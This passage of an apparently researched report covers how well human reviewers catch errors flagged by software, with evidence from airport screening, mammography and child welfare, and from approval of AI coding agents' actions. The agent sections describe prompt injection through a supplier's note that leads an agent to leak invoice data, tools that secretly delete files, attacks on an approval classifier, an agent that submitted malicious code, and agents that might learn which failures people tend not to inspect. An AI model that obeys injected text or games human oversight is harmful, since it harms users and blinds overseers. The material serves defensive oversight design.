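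### How many seeded cases to plant

Seeded cases give the most direct measurement. If a reviewer rejects 40 of 50 planted bad cases, her estimated catch rate is 80%, but she might have rejected 36 or 44 of a different 50. When the true catch rate is *c* and there are *n* seeded cases, about 95% of estimates fall within

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

of the true figure. Setting this margin to ten percentage points gives *n* = 384 × *c*(1 − *c*).

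| True catch rate | Seeded cases needed for a margin of 10 points | For a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 |

An organisation doesn't know the catch rate in advance, so it should plan for 97 seeded cases, the number needed in the worst case. The cases also have to differ, because planting the same deletion command 97 times would measure only how well reviewers recognise that command.

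Collecting 97 answers can take a long time. The shorter queue in the earlier example contained 57 cases. If that were a team's daily workload and the organisation planted three more cases each day, it would need 33 working days to measure the team as a whole. Measuring each of five reviewers separately would take about 160 days.

Planting bad cases also makes them more common in the queue, which could make reviewers stricter. In the longer queue of 867 cases, 2% were bad, and adding 26 planted ones would raise that share to 5%. The organisation also needs to plant some good cases to measure false alarms.

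### Inserted threats at airports

Airports use seeded cases on a large scale through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an item. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted an item into 2.9% of bag images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

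The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners at the X-ray machines found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. They found a higher share of the inserted images, so scores on those images overstate the share of real threats a screener would catch. One reason may be that some inserted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic.

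The scores were still useful for comparing screeners. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But the airport needed many images to tell good screeners from poor ones. In the first half-year, it took 93 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners now scored so well that their scores differed little. It is unclear whether they had become better at finding threats or had only learned to recognize the images.

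Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener had seen.

The feedback also creates a risk, because a screener who is told that the system did not insert anything may wrongly assume that the bag is harmless. Covert tests remind screeners that a threat can be real.

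### Second reviews and later outcomes

An organisation can avoid artificial cases by having an expert re-examine real ones, but then it needs many more cases. To find 97 bad cases, the expert would have to review about 4,850 if 2% of the queue is bad, or about 335 if 29% is bad.

An expert second reviewer can also overlook what the first reviewer overlooked. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* describes an expert's second review of 33,819 X-ray security images that human inspectors and a detection model had already judged. The inspectors had rejected 90% of the images that the expert thought they should reject (7,787 of 8,627). The model had rejected 96% of them, but it had also rejected 20% of the harmless images, compared with the inspectors' 5%.

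These results don't count contraband that both the inspectors and the model missed. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed it in about 38 images. The number would be higher if people and software tend to miss the same items, as they did when Anthropic planted dangerous commands. The expert was also assessing others' decisions and may have anchored on them. Both catch rates are therefore probably too high, though 38 extra misses would lower the inspectors' rate by less than half a percentage point.

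Waiting for outcomes can uncover errors that every reviewer missed, but the number found depends on how long the organisation waits. In breast screening, some missed cancers come to light as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports a prevalence of 0.64–0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71–1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers. Studies that count only cancers found at screening can't measure what share of cancers a programme catches, because they leave out the ones it missed.

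Radiologists appear to miss more cancers when a study follows patients for longer, because cancers diagnosed later count as misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in five British screening services for 39 months and found that the first radiologist to read a mammogram had caught 43.7% of their cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's national programme, where two radiologists read each examination, caught 69.9–71.7% between 2011 and 2016. The second reader explains some of this gap. But some cancers diagnosed three years later can't have been visible on the original mammogram, so the radiologist who cleared it made no mistake.

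In many queues, the organisation can also observe outcomes only for the actions reviewers approve. If the programmer rejects the deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have destroyed a colleague's work. The organisation can therefore count her wrong approvals if someone reports the harm, but it can't count her wrong rejections.

### What reversals on appeal can measure

Appeals reveal only errors that someone notices and has a reason to contest, so they measure different things depending on what the reviewer approved. At Cigna, the software proposed denials and doctors signed them, so a successful appeal exposed an error that the doctor should have caught. In content moderation, appeals usually come from people whose posts were removed, and a reversal shows that the platform removed a harmless post. Someone whose harmful post was allowed by a moderator has no reason to appeal, so these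 appeals can't measure how often moderators catch harmful posts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how many moderation decisions they reverse after complaints. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, users contest 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,200 posts, it has reversed 30% of the contested removals and 1.2% of all removals. Even if the platform judged every appeal correctly, the share of removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.2% to 97.2%, depending on how many of the 96,000 uncontested removals were wrong.

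A rising reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. Moderators may be making more mistakes, or the platform may have made appealing easier for people with good cases. If software removes most of the posts, the rate mainly reflects the software's errors. To measure moderators' errors, a platform would have to report reversals of human decisions separately and check a random sample of posts that nobody contested.

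### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Some of the best evidence on real outcomes comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

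The filter therefore determined how many people read each case, with a minimum of one. The screen-reading workload still fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also gives the detection rates in the table. The other figures come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

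| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial established that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%, the limit its researchers had set in advance, which is a notable result for a method that needed far fewer readings. It did not establish the 12% cut in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline or the "fewer missed cancer cases" reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio between the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a moderate increase.

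The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported readers found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Counting both screening and interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI support and about 6.76 without it, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours.

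Some of that difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that stayed hidden throughout the interval in the standard group. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. If the standard group really had 7.95 cancers per 1,000, its readers caught 63% of them rather than 74%. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many of the hidden cancers were dangerous, so it can't show whether those readers missed something that mattered.

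False positives did not rise noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive.

The trial compared two complete methods, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from human judgement. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, provides some evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). People were still involved, because a conference of radiologists reviewed the examinations that the software scored above a set level.

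### Alerts and "normal" tags in Germany

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national mammography screening programme, recorded more of what radiologists did with each kind of machine output. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used software from Vara. Some of Vara's staff took part in the research.

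The software tagged 59.4% of these examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also classified 1.5% as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read those images unaided, and an alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if she concluded that nothing was wrong. She could then accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The accepted alerts led to 541 women being recalled for further tests, and 204 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, though each examination also had a second reader who might have noticed a few. Two to three years of follow-up should show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer. Until then, a catch rate for the alerts can't be calculated.

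After adjusting for which radiologists used the software and on which examinations, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance.

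The adjustment matters because radiologists chose their own software for each examination. Some used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked a zoom function they wanted. Without adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

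The "normal" tags could have caused omission errors by making radiologists less alert. The software also classified the examinations that radiologists read without it, so readings with and without the software can be compared.

| Examinations the software classed as normal | Read with AI support | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
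| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 examinations | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists using the software found cancer in these examinations only about half as often as those without it. Automation bias would predict this, but radiologists using the software sent just as many of the examinations to a conference and recalled slightly more, which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. The difference is based on 45 cancers, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in 20. Selection could also explain it, because if radiologists moved images they had doubts about to the other viewer, more of the cancers would be counted in the right-hand column. The follow-up will help here too, by showing how many women with a "normal" tag later developed an interval cancer.

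Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on the most suspicious ones. The mean for a normal-tagged examination was 39 seconds, so reading all 154,891 once would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

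Automating those readings would therefore free a great deal of time, but it would miss about one cancer that radiologists would otherwise find for every 7,700 women tagged normal. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the radiologists used the time, since spending it on alerts and unclear images might improve those readings.

### Airport staff who resolve machine alarms

The closest equivalent to an escalation queue in airport security is alarm resolution. Software marks areas of an X-ray image that may contain explosives, and a screener decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a search. Alternatively, every bag with an alarm can go directly to a search, so that nobody can dismiss an alarm from the image alone.

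Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners in a simulation where all the bombs, guns and knives were hidden inside electronic devices. One group saw the devices in trays without decision support software, and a second saw them in trays with it. A third group had the software but saw the devices packed inside bags, as some airports now allow.

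The software helped screeners find bombs when the devices were in trays. When the devices were inside bags, screeners dismissed many alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs that the software had failed to mark. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the software, though a bomb inside a laptop in a full bag is hard to see anyway.

Dismissing alarms looks like the opposite of automation bias. Each screener with the software saw 384 images containing 16 bombs. The software marked 12 of the bombs and about 33 images without explosives, so only about 27% of its alarms were correct. That rate justifies a search when a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, but screeners who couldn't check the alarms may have learned to distrust them.

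If a screener accepted 80% of the true alarms and found none of the unmarked bombs, she would catch nine or ten of the 16. Searching every marked bag would catch 12, provided the search was thorough. In this case, the screener makes detection worse by cancelling some correct alarms. In practice, she would also find some unmarked bombs and spare many passengers an unnecessary search. Huegli and colleagues recommend always searching a bag with an explosives alarm.

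An alarm can also draw attention to the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave professional screeners up to 15 seconds for each image. In some images the software marked a harmless area as a possible explosive while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners missed more knives when the software made these errors, even though they knew it could. The alarm gave them good reason to suspect the bag, but a screener could correctly judge the marked area harmless, clear the bag and miss the knife.

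These simulations had far more threats than screeners see at a real checkpoint. Nearly all explosives alarms at airports are false, which would give screeners even more reason to dismiss them.

### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best-known example of reviewers correcting a faulty system at work comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate a report. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen marked an investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

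The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores because of a technical fault. In many cases it had recorded a zero where the family had a relevant history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been good, since after an investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers also investigated high-risk families about equally often regardless of the displayed score.

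Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They overruled the software in 43% of the mistaken cases, even though this required a supervisor's approval, so they were far from rubber-stamping its decisions. But they also overruled it in about a third of all mandatory cases, so they were only modestly able to pick out the mistaken ones. For scores that were too high but below the mandatory level, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear pattern.

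A "correct" score here is the score the software would have given without the fault, and it could still be wrong about the family. Whether a family was offered services is a better test, but that also depends on a social worker's judgement, and nobody knows what would have happened to the families the county did not investigate.

The fault may also have been unusually easy to correct. Workers heard the call, which the software did not use, and could look up the family's real history in the county's records. They had also done the job without a score before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well. They also suggest that showing only a number may have helped, because a summary of the family's records could have persuaded workers not to open the originals.

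Human reviewers have also stopped an AI agent. In July 2026, a software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. However, the institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### What separates the successes from the failures

No study has compared these settings directly, and each measured success differently. Some explanations fit the record better than others, though.

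How reviewers respond to an alarm seems to depend at least as much on whether they can check it as on how common real cases are. Only about 0.6% of the women in the German study had cancer, but radiologists found many cancers. In the airport simulation, about 27% of alarms were true, and screeners dismissed many of them.

Feedback doesn't explain the pattern either. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they have found an inserted image. Radiologists can learn fairly soon whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but may wait years to learn about a cancer they missed. The child-welfare workers could learn something from the families they investigated and very little from the rest, yet they corrected many of the scores that were too low. They may have used skill gained from earlier experience, or simply had the relevant facts available.

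Expertise helps only if reviewers can use it. The radiologists and the call workers were trained to do the task without software. Cigna's doctors were too, but they signed denials without opening patients' files. The airport screeners were certified professionals, but packing the devices into bags made them dismiss alarms they might otherwise have believed.

Independent information seems to explain the results better. A call worker who saw a low score could find in the records what the software had left out. A German radiologist looked at the same images as the software but had formed her own view of them before any alert appeared. The airport screener had the same image as the software and could not look inside the laptop, whereas a person who opens the bag to search it gets evidence that the software did not have.

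Polish caseworkers interviewed every unemployed person and still seldom changed the software's recommendation, so having information isn't enough if using it takes time or invites blame. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on the most suspicious examinations, far longer than Cigna's doctors spent on a denial. More time alone wouldn't have helped the airport screener, because looking longer at the same image wouldn't have shown what was in the laptop.

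## Queue designs meant to keep attention on ambiguous cases

Reviewers can misjudge ambiguous cases because they lack time, lack information or are tired, and a queue design that addresses one of these problems may leave the others in place. An organisation therefore needs to know which problem a design addresses before adopting it. Researchers have proposed many designs but tested few on people, so much of the evidence comes from simulations or studies of other kinds of work.

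### How many cases to escalate

The ordinary deferral rule sends a case to a person if she is at least as likely as the model to get it right, but it ignores how the extra work affects her later decisions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a filter that accounts for this effect.

Suppose each review lowers a reviewer's accuracy on later cases by 0.12 percentage points, and she has 60 more cases to judge in the session. Sending her one extra case now reduces her expected number of correct answers later by about 0.07 (60 × 0.0012). The case is worth sending only if she is at least 7 percentage points more likely than the model to get it right. The last case of the session can't affect later ones, so it is worth sending if she has any advantage over the model.

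FALCON learns a rule of this kind by practising on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. For each image, it takes into account how many the person has already judged. It earns a reward for every correct answer, whoever gives it, and a penalty if the person's share of the work falls outside set limits. The simulated person warms up briefly and then tires. Once she is past her peak, her accuracy after *n* judgements is

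base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₀)))

where *n*₀ is the midpoint of the decline and *k* is its steepness. With one of the example settings and a 100-image session, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five judgements, and falls to about 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four sets of images. FALCON's accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between person and machine, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competitor's. On one set, its advantage was 0.8 points when people tired very little and 5.0 points when they tired quickly. The method therefore helps most where fatigue is severe, so an organisation would first have to establish how severe its reviewers' fatigue is.

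The only human data comes from a 1997 mammogram study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Zhang and colleagues applied that decline to simulated people judging images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. But at any point in a session, the simulated person is equally accurate on every image. Real reviewers make more mistakes on hard cases, which are the ones a filter tends to escalate, so the tests do not establish that FALCON would help with ambiguous cases.

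Turan used a simpler simulation to ask how many actions a filter should escalate. The simulated reviewer makes no errors for the first *C* reviews. Her reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The filter's scores were real and came from the same 125 agent actions as in the earlier test.

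| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Bad actions let through at that share | Bad actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases because the tired reviewer approved bad actions she would have caught when fresh. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed curve. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let the fewest bad actions through.

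The 64% and 72% are not targets for a real queue. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were "bad", and 52 of those 83 only needed someone's approval, so approving them might have been correct. In a stream of mostly harmless actions, the best share would probably be much lower. The simulated filter also could not block anything. Blocking the actions with the highest scores would leave the reviewer more attention for the doubtful ones.

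Another way to shorten the queue is to require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this, and would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. It is hard to decide what counts as a demonstration. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from its user's approvals. In a test with simulated users, the agent inferred from one user's 95% approval rate that the user wanted fewer check-ins. It stopped asking for review of low-risk plans but still asked about security-sensitive files. A user who approved actions without reading the prompts would have had the same effect. Audits of the agent's actions would be a safer basis for relaxing approval than a high approval rate.

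### What the reviewer sees

A risk score shows the programmer that the filter flagged the branch deletion as doubtful, but not why. The Dutch officials who received only a high score had to search the whole file. If the filter also gives a reason, such as "The request does not specify whether branches on the shared server count," the programmer can resolve the doubt immediately.

The reason given for escalating a case can also narrow the reviewer's attention too much. Airport screeners missed more knives when software marked a harmless area elsewhere in the bag. Similarly, a programmer who reads a reason about the server might overlook a mistake in the pattern of branch names. The reason should therefore describe what the filter could not determine, without suggesting that everything else is fine.

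In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) suggest a filter with three verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown. The filter would settle allowed and violation cases itself and send unknown cases to a person with a statement of the missing evidence. This would direct attention to cases where a person might add something, but they have not tested it with reviewers. In their test of the monitoring software, only eight of 240 cases were unknown, though there would be many more if the software's records were incomplete.

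Hossain and colleagues tested a related idea, showing the consequences of an action instead of the action alone. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the permission request doesn't show the user that the file contains data she said not to send.

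Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them bad. Each person used one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The ledger linked this statement to the relevant log entries but did not say whether the action broke the user's rule.

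| Display | Bad requests approved (of 120) | Good requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Instruction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

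Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After statistical adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Organising the facts may therefore have made no difference to what people approved. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

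People also rejected more good requests as the displays became more detailed, so part of the effect may be a lower threshold for rejection. But they did become better at telling good requests from bad ones. In signal detection terms, the separation between the two rose from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to about 1.8 with the ledger.

A detailed display is much more practical once a filter has shortened the queue. Reviewers take about 17 seconds longer per case with the ledger than with the short description. If the study's results held in the two queues from the earlier example, using the ledger in the queue of 867 cases would add about four hours of work, catch about six more dangerous actions and cause about 49 more wrong rejections. In the queue of 57, it would add 16 minutes, catch about five more dangerous actions and cause about two more wrong rejections.

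Half the requests these volunteers saw were bad, and reviewers who rarely see a bad request may not do as well. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either display. Every statement in the study was correct. A wrong statement could cause automation bias, and nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice one.

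The software behind the ledger records the agent's actions itself instead of relying on the agent's description of them, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably describe its actions in a way that fits the misunderstanding. If the programmer reads "deleting stale branches", she learns that the agent believes the branches are stale. To check, she would need something like a list from the server showing who last changed each branch and when.

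Wu and colleagues gather such evidence by running the command before anyone approves it. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the working environment, runs the command in a sandbox and records the files it changes, the protected files it reads and the connections it attempts. It shortens this record by about 99% and passes it to a language model, which either keeps the result or restores the saved copy. In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies also read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside servers, which a reviewer could not have seen from the command alone.

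To test Caper, Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. They also created a harmless version of each task with the same request and command. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, while systems that read only the text tended to block both versions. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers ran its classifier on a different company's model, so the result does not measure how well Anthropic's product works.

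The approver in this experiment was a language model, so we don't know how much people would gain from seeing the same report. Caper cannot reverse effects outside the sandbox, so it cuts off the network. It would therefore record the branch deletion as a failed attempt to reach the server, without showing which branches would have been deleted. For actions like this, the designer needs a separate way to preview the result and should tell the reviewer that she cannot undo the action.

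### How the reviewer decides

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose more than twenty measures to support people who oversee AI agents. One is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which is meant to prevent anchoring. It also leaves a record of each time reviewers changed their judgement after seeing the machine's, so an organisation can count how often the change was for the better.

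Mitchell and colleagues do not measure the effect of their proposals, but some studies described earlier used this order. The German radiologists read each mammogram before seeing any alert and still benefited from the alerts. But the order does not remove the machine's influence, since physicians who first answered the skin-condition questions on their own gave up some right answers after seeing CORA's wrong ones.

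Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer takes longer, and it is harder to arrange when the case is itself a machine's proposal. If an agent proposes deleting several branches, for example, the programmer can't judge the deletion before she knows about it, but the software could first ask her which branches she wants to remove and then show her any differences from the agent's list. This would be reasonable before an irreversible deletion, though tedious if repeated for fifty routine commands.

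A related measure is to make the reviewer think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, and offering a choice of several actions instead of a single one to accept or reject. The programmer might have to choose between deleting her local branches only, three named branches on the server, or all the matches. It would be hard to choose without thinking about what she meant.

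Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that interventions of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may like such systems less. Repeated questions can also become routine, as filling in logs did for the operators Bainbridge described. If reviewers have to write reasons for rejections, they should also have to write them for approvals. Otherwise the requirement will discourage rejection, as it did in the Polish job centres.

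A second reviewer can help when they are unlikely to repeat the first reviewer's errors. If each catches 80% of bad cases and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. But suppose 60% of bad cases are obvious and both reviewers always catch them, while the other 40% are ambiguous and each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching them. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they miss 10%. The second reviewer helps less in this example because both people struggle with the same cases.

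If either of two reviewers can reject a case, false alarms rise. Two people who each wrongly reject 10% of good cases would together reject up to 19%. An organisation could instead identify ambiguous cases directly by sending only the reviewers' disagreements to a third person. The second reviewer must not see the first decision, and may still take less care if she knows someone else is checking. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors. Double review also doubles the labour, so it suits a short queue of serious cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose an additional human review only for consequential actions, and say that nobody should review an output they stand to benefit from.

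Approving a whole plan instead of each command reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer judge how the steps fit together. Users reject plans much more often than commands, though some only want changes. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A plan to delete branches older than 90 days might be sensible, but the command the agent later writes could match the wrong branches. The software therefore needs to compare each command with the plan and ask for approval again if they differ.

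Reviewing a completed batch of work avoids this problem because the reviewer sees the actual changes. It is suitable only if she can still undo them, so it works for editing a project's files but not for deleting shared branches.

### Checks on the reviewer and the filter

Seeded cases measure a catch rate, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one should also trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Telling reviewers when they miss one would show them wrong approvals they might otherwise never hear about. Wolfe's bursts of common targets are the best evidence that such feedback helps, though they also increased false alarms.

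A single miss is weak evidence that someone needs retraining, since a reviewer who catches 90% of bad cases will still miss one in ten. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. If they did, reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases without examining the others any better.

Seeded cases with a known answer cannot test how a reviewer handles ambiguity. An organisation could seed the queue with past cases on which a panel disagreed and record whether the reviewer opens the evidence or asks a question, without scoring the verdict. This would at least distinguish a considered approval from a quick one.

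None of these checks will find a bad case that the filter cleared. For that, someone has to examine a random sample of cleared cases. Banks call this below-the-line testing, because the sampled cases scored below the line at which the software raises an alert. Such an audit could also find dangerous actions that nobody had noticed, which Anthropic's set of 52 real actions excluded.

When bad cases are rare, reviewers must check many randomly sampled cleared actions to find one. In the earlier example, the two-stage filter cleared 9,943 of 10,000 actions, and about 3.4 of those were dangerous. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 cleared actions would contain no dangerous ones about 71% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the organisation would need to examine nearly 8,800 cleared actions, drawn over many days.

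A clean audit also doesn't rule out missed cases. If an audit of *n* cases finds no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad cases is roughly 3/*n*. After a clean audit of 1,000 actions, the filter could still be missing about 30 dangerous actions in every 10,000, which is more than the example contains in total.

Sampling cases just below the threshold more heavily can help. For example, the organisation might examine one in five of those cases and one in 100 of the rest. Each bad case found in the first group then represents five in the full stream, and each one found in the second represents 100. The organisation should still sample the second group, because many of auto mode's misses were confident errors that would not appear near the threshold.

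The audited cases can also go into the ordinary queue without a label. This gives reviewers some practice recognizing routine cases. But adding 57 routine cases to a queue of 57 would double the work and cut the share of dangerous cases from 29% to about 15%. In the earlier model, where a reviewer adjusts her threshold to prevalence and both kinds of error are equally serious, her catch rate would fall from 71% to about 55%. A reviewer who can see everything the filter used has no reason to change her threshold this way, but people may do so anyway.

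Separate practice sessions would avoid this problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The findings on skill loss in colonoscopy give some reason to try this but do not show how much practice is enough.

They also recommend enforced breaks and shifts shared among several people. The mammogram figures suggest roughly how much breaks could help. If a radiologist's performance fell steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, the average would be 72%. If a break after 50 readings restored her completely, the average would be 75%. This modest gain would be smaller if the break restored her only partly. Limiting load also requires a rule for cases left over at the end of a shift. If they go ahead automatically, the limit only shifts errors to those cases, so irreversible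 actions should wait.

### Replacing approval with automatic review

The alternative to improving per-action approval is to let software do most of the approving. Anthropic argues from its tester study and session data that this is safer than what users do now. In October 2026, the company said auto mode would also become the default for most of its other apps on several plans.

Developers can also repair an automatic reviewer and test it again within weeks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Retraining thousands of programmers would be much harder. But the classifier's remaining blind spots affect everyone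 who uses it.

Willison (2026) prefers auto mode to constant prompts but doubts that any version of it could stop certain attacks. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a helper program before running some tests. The command looks like normal setup, but the program steals the user's data. He prefers to limit what the agent can access, which would also leave fewer decisions for a person or a classifier.

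Mitchell and colleagues object to current agent design more broadly. They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to people who oversee agents, and add that weak oversight can feed back into training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and do little to expose doubts. An agent might also learn which failures people tend not to inspect.

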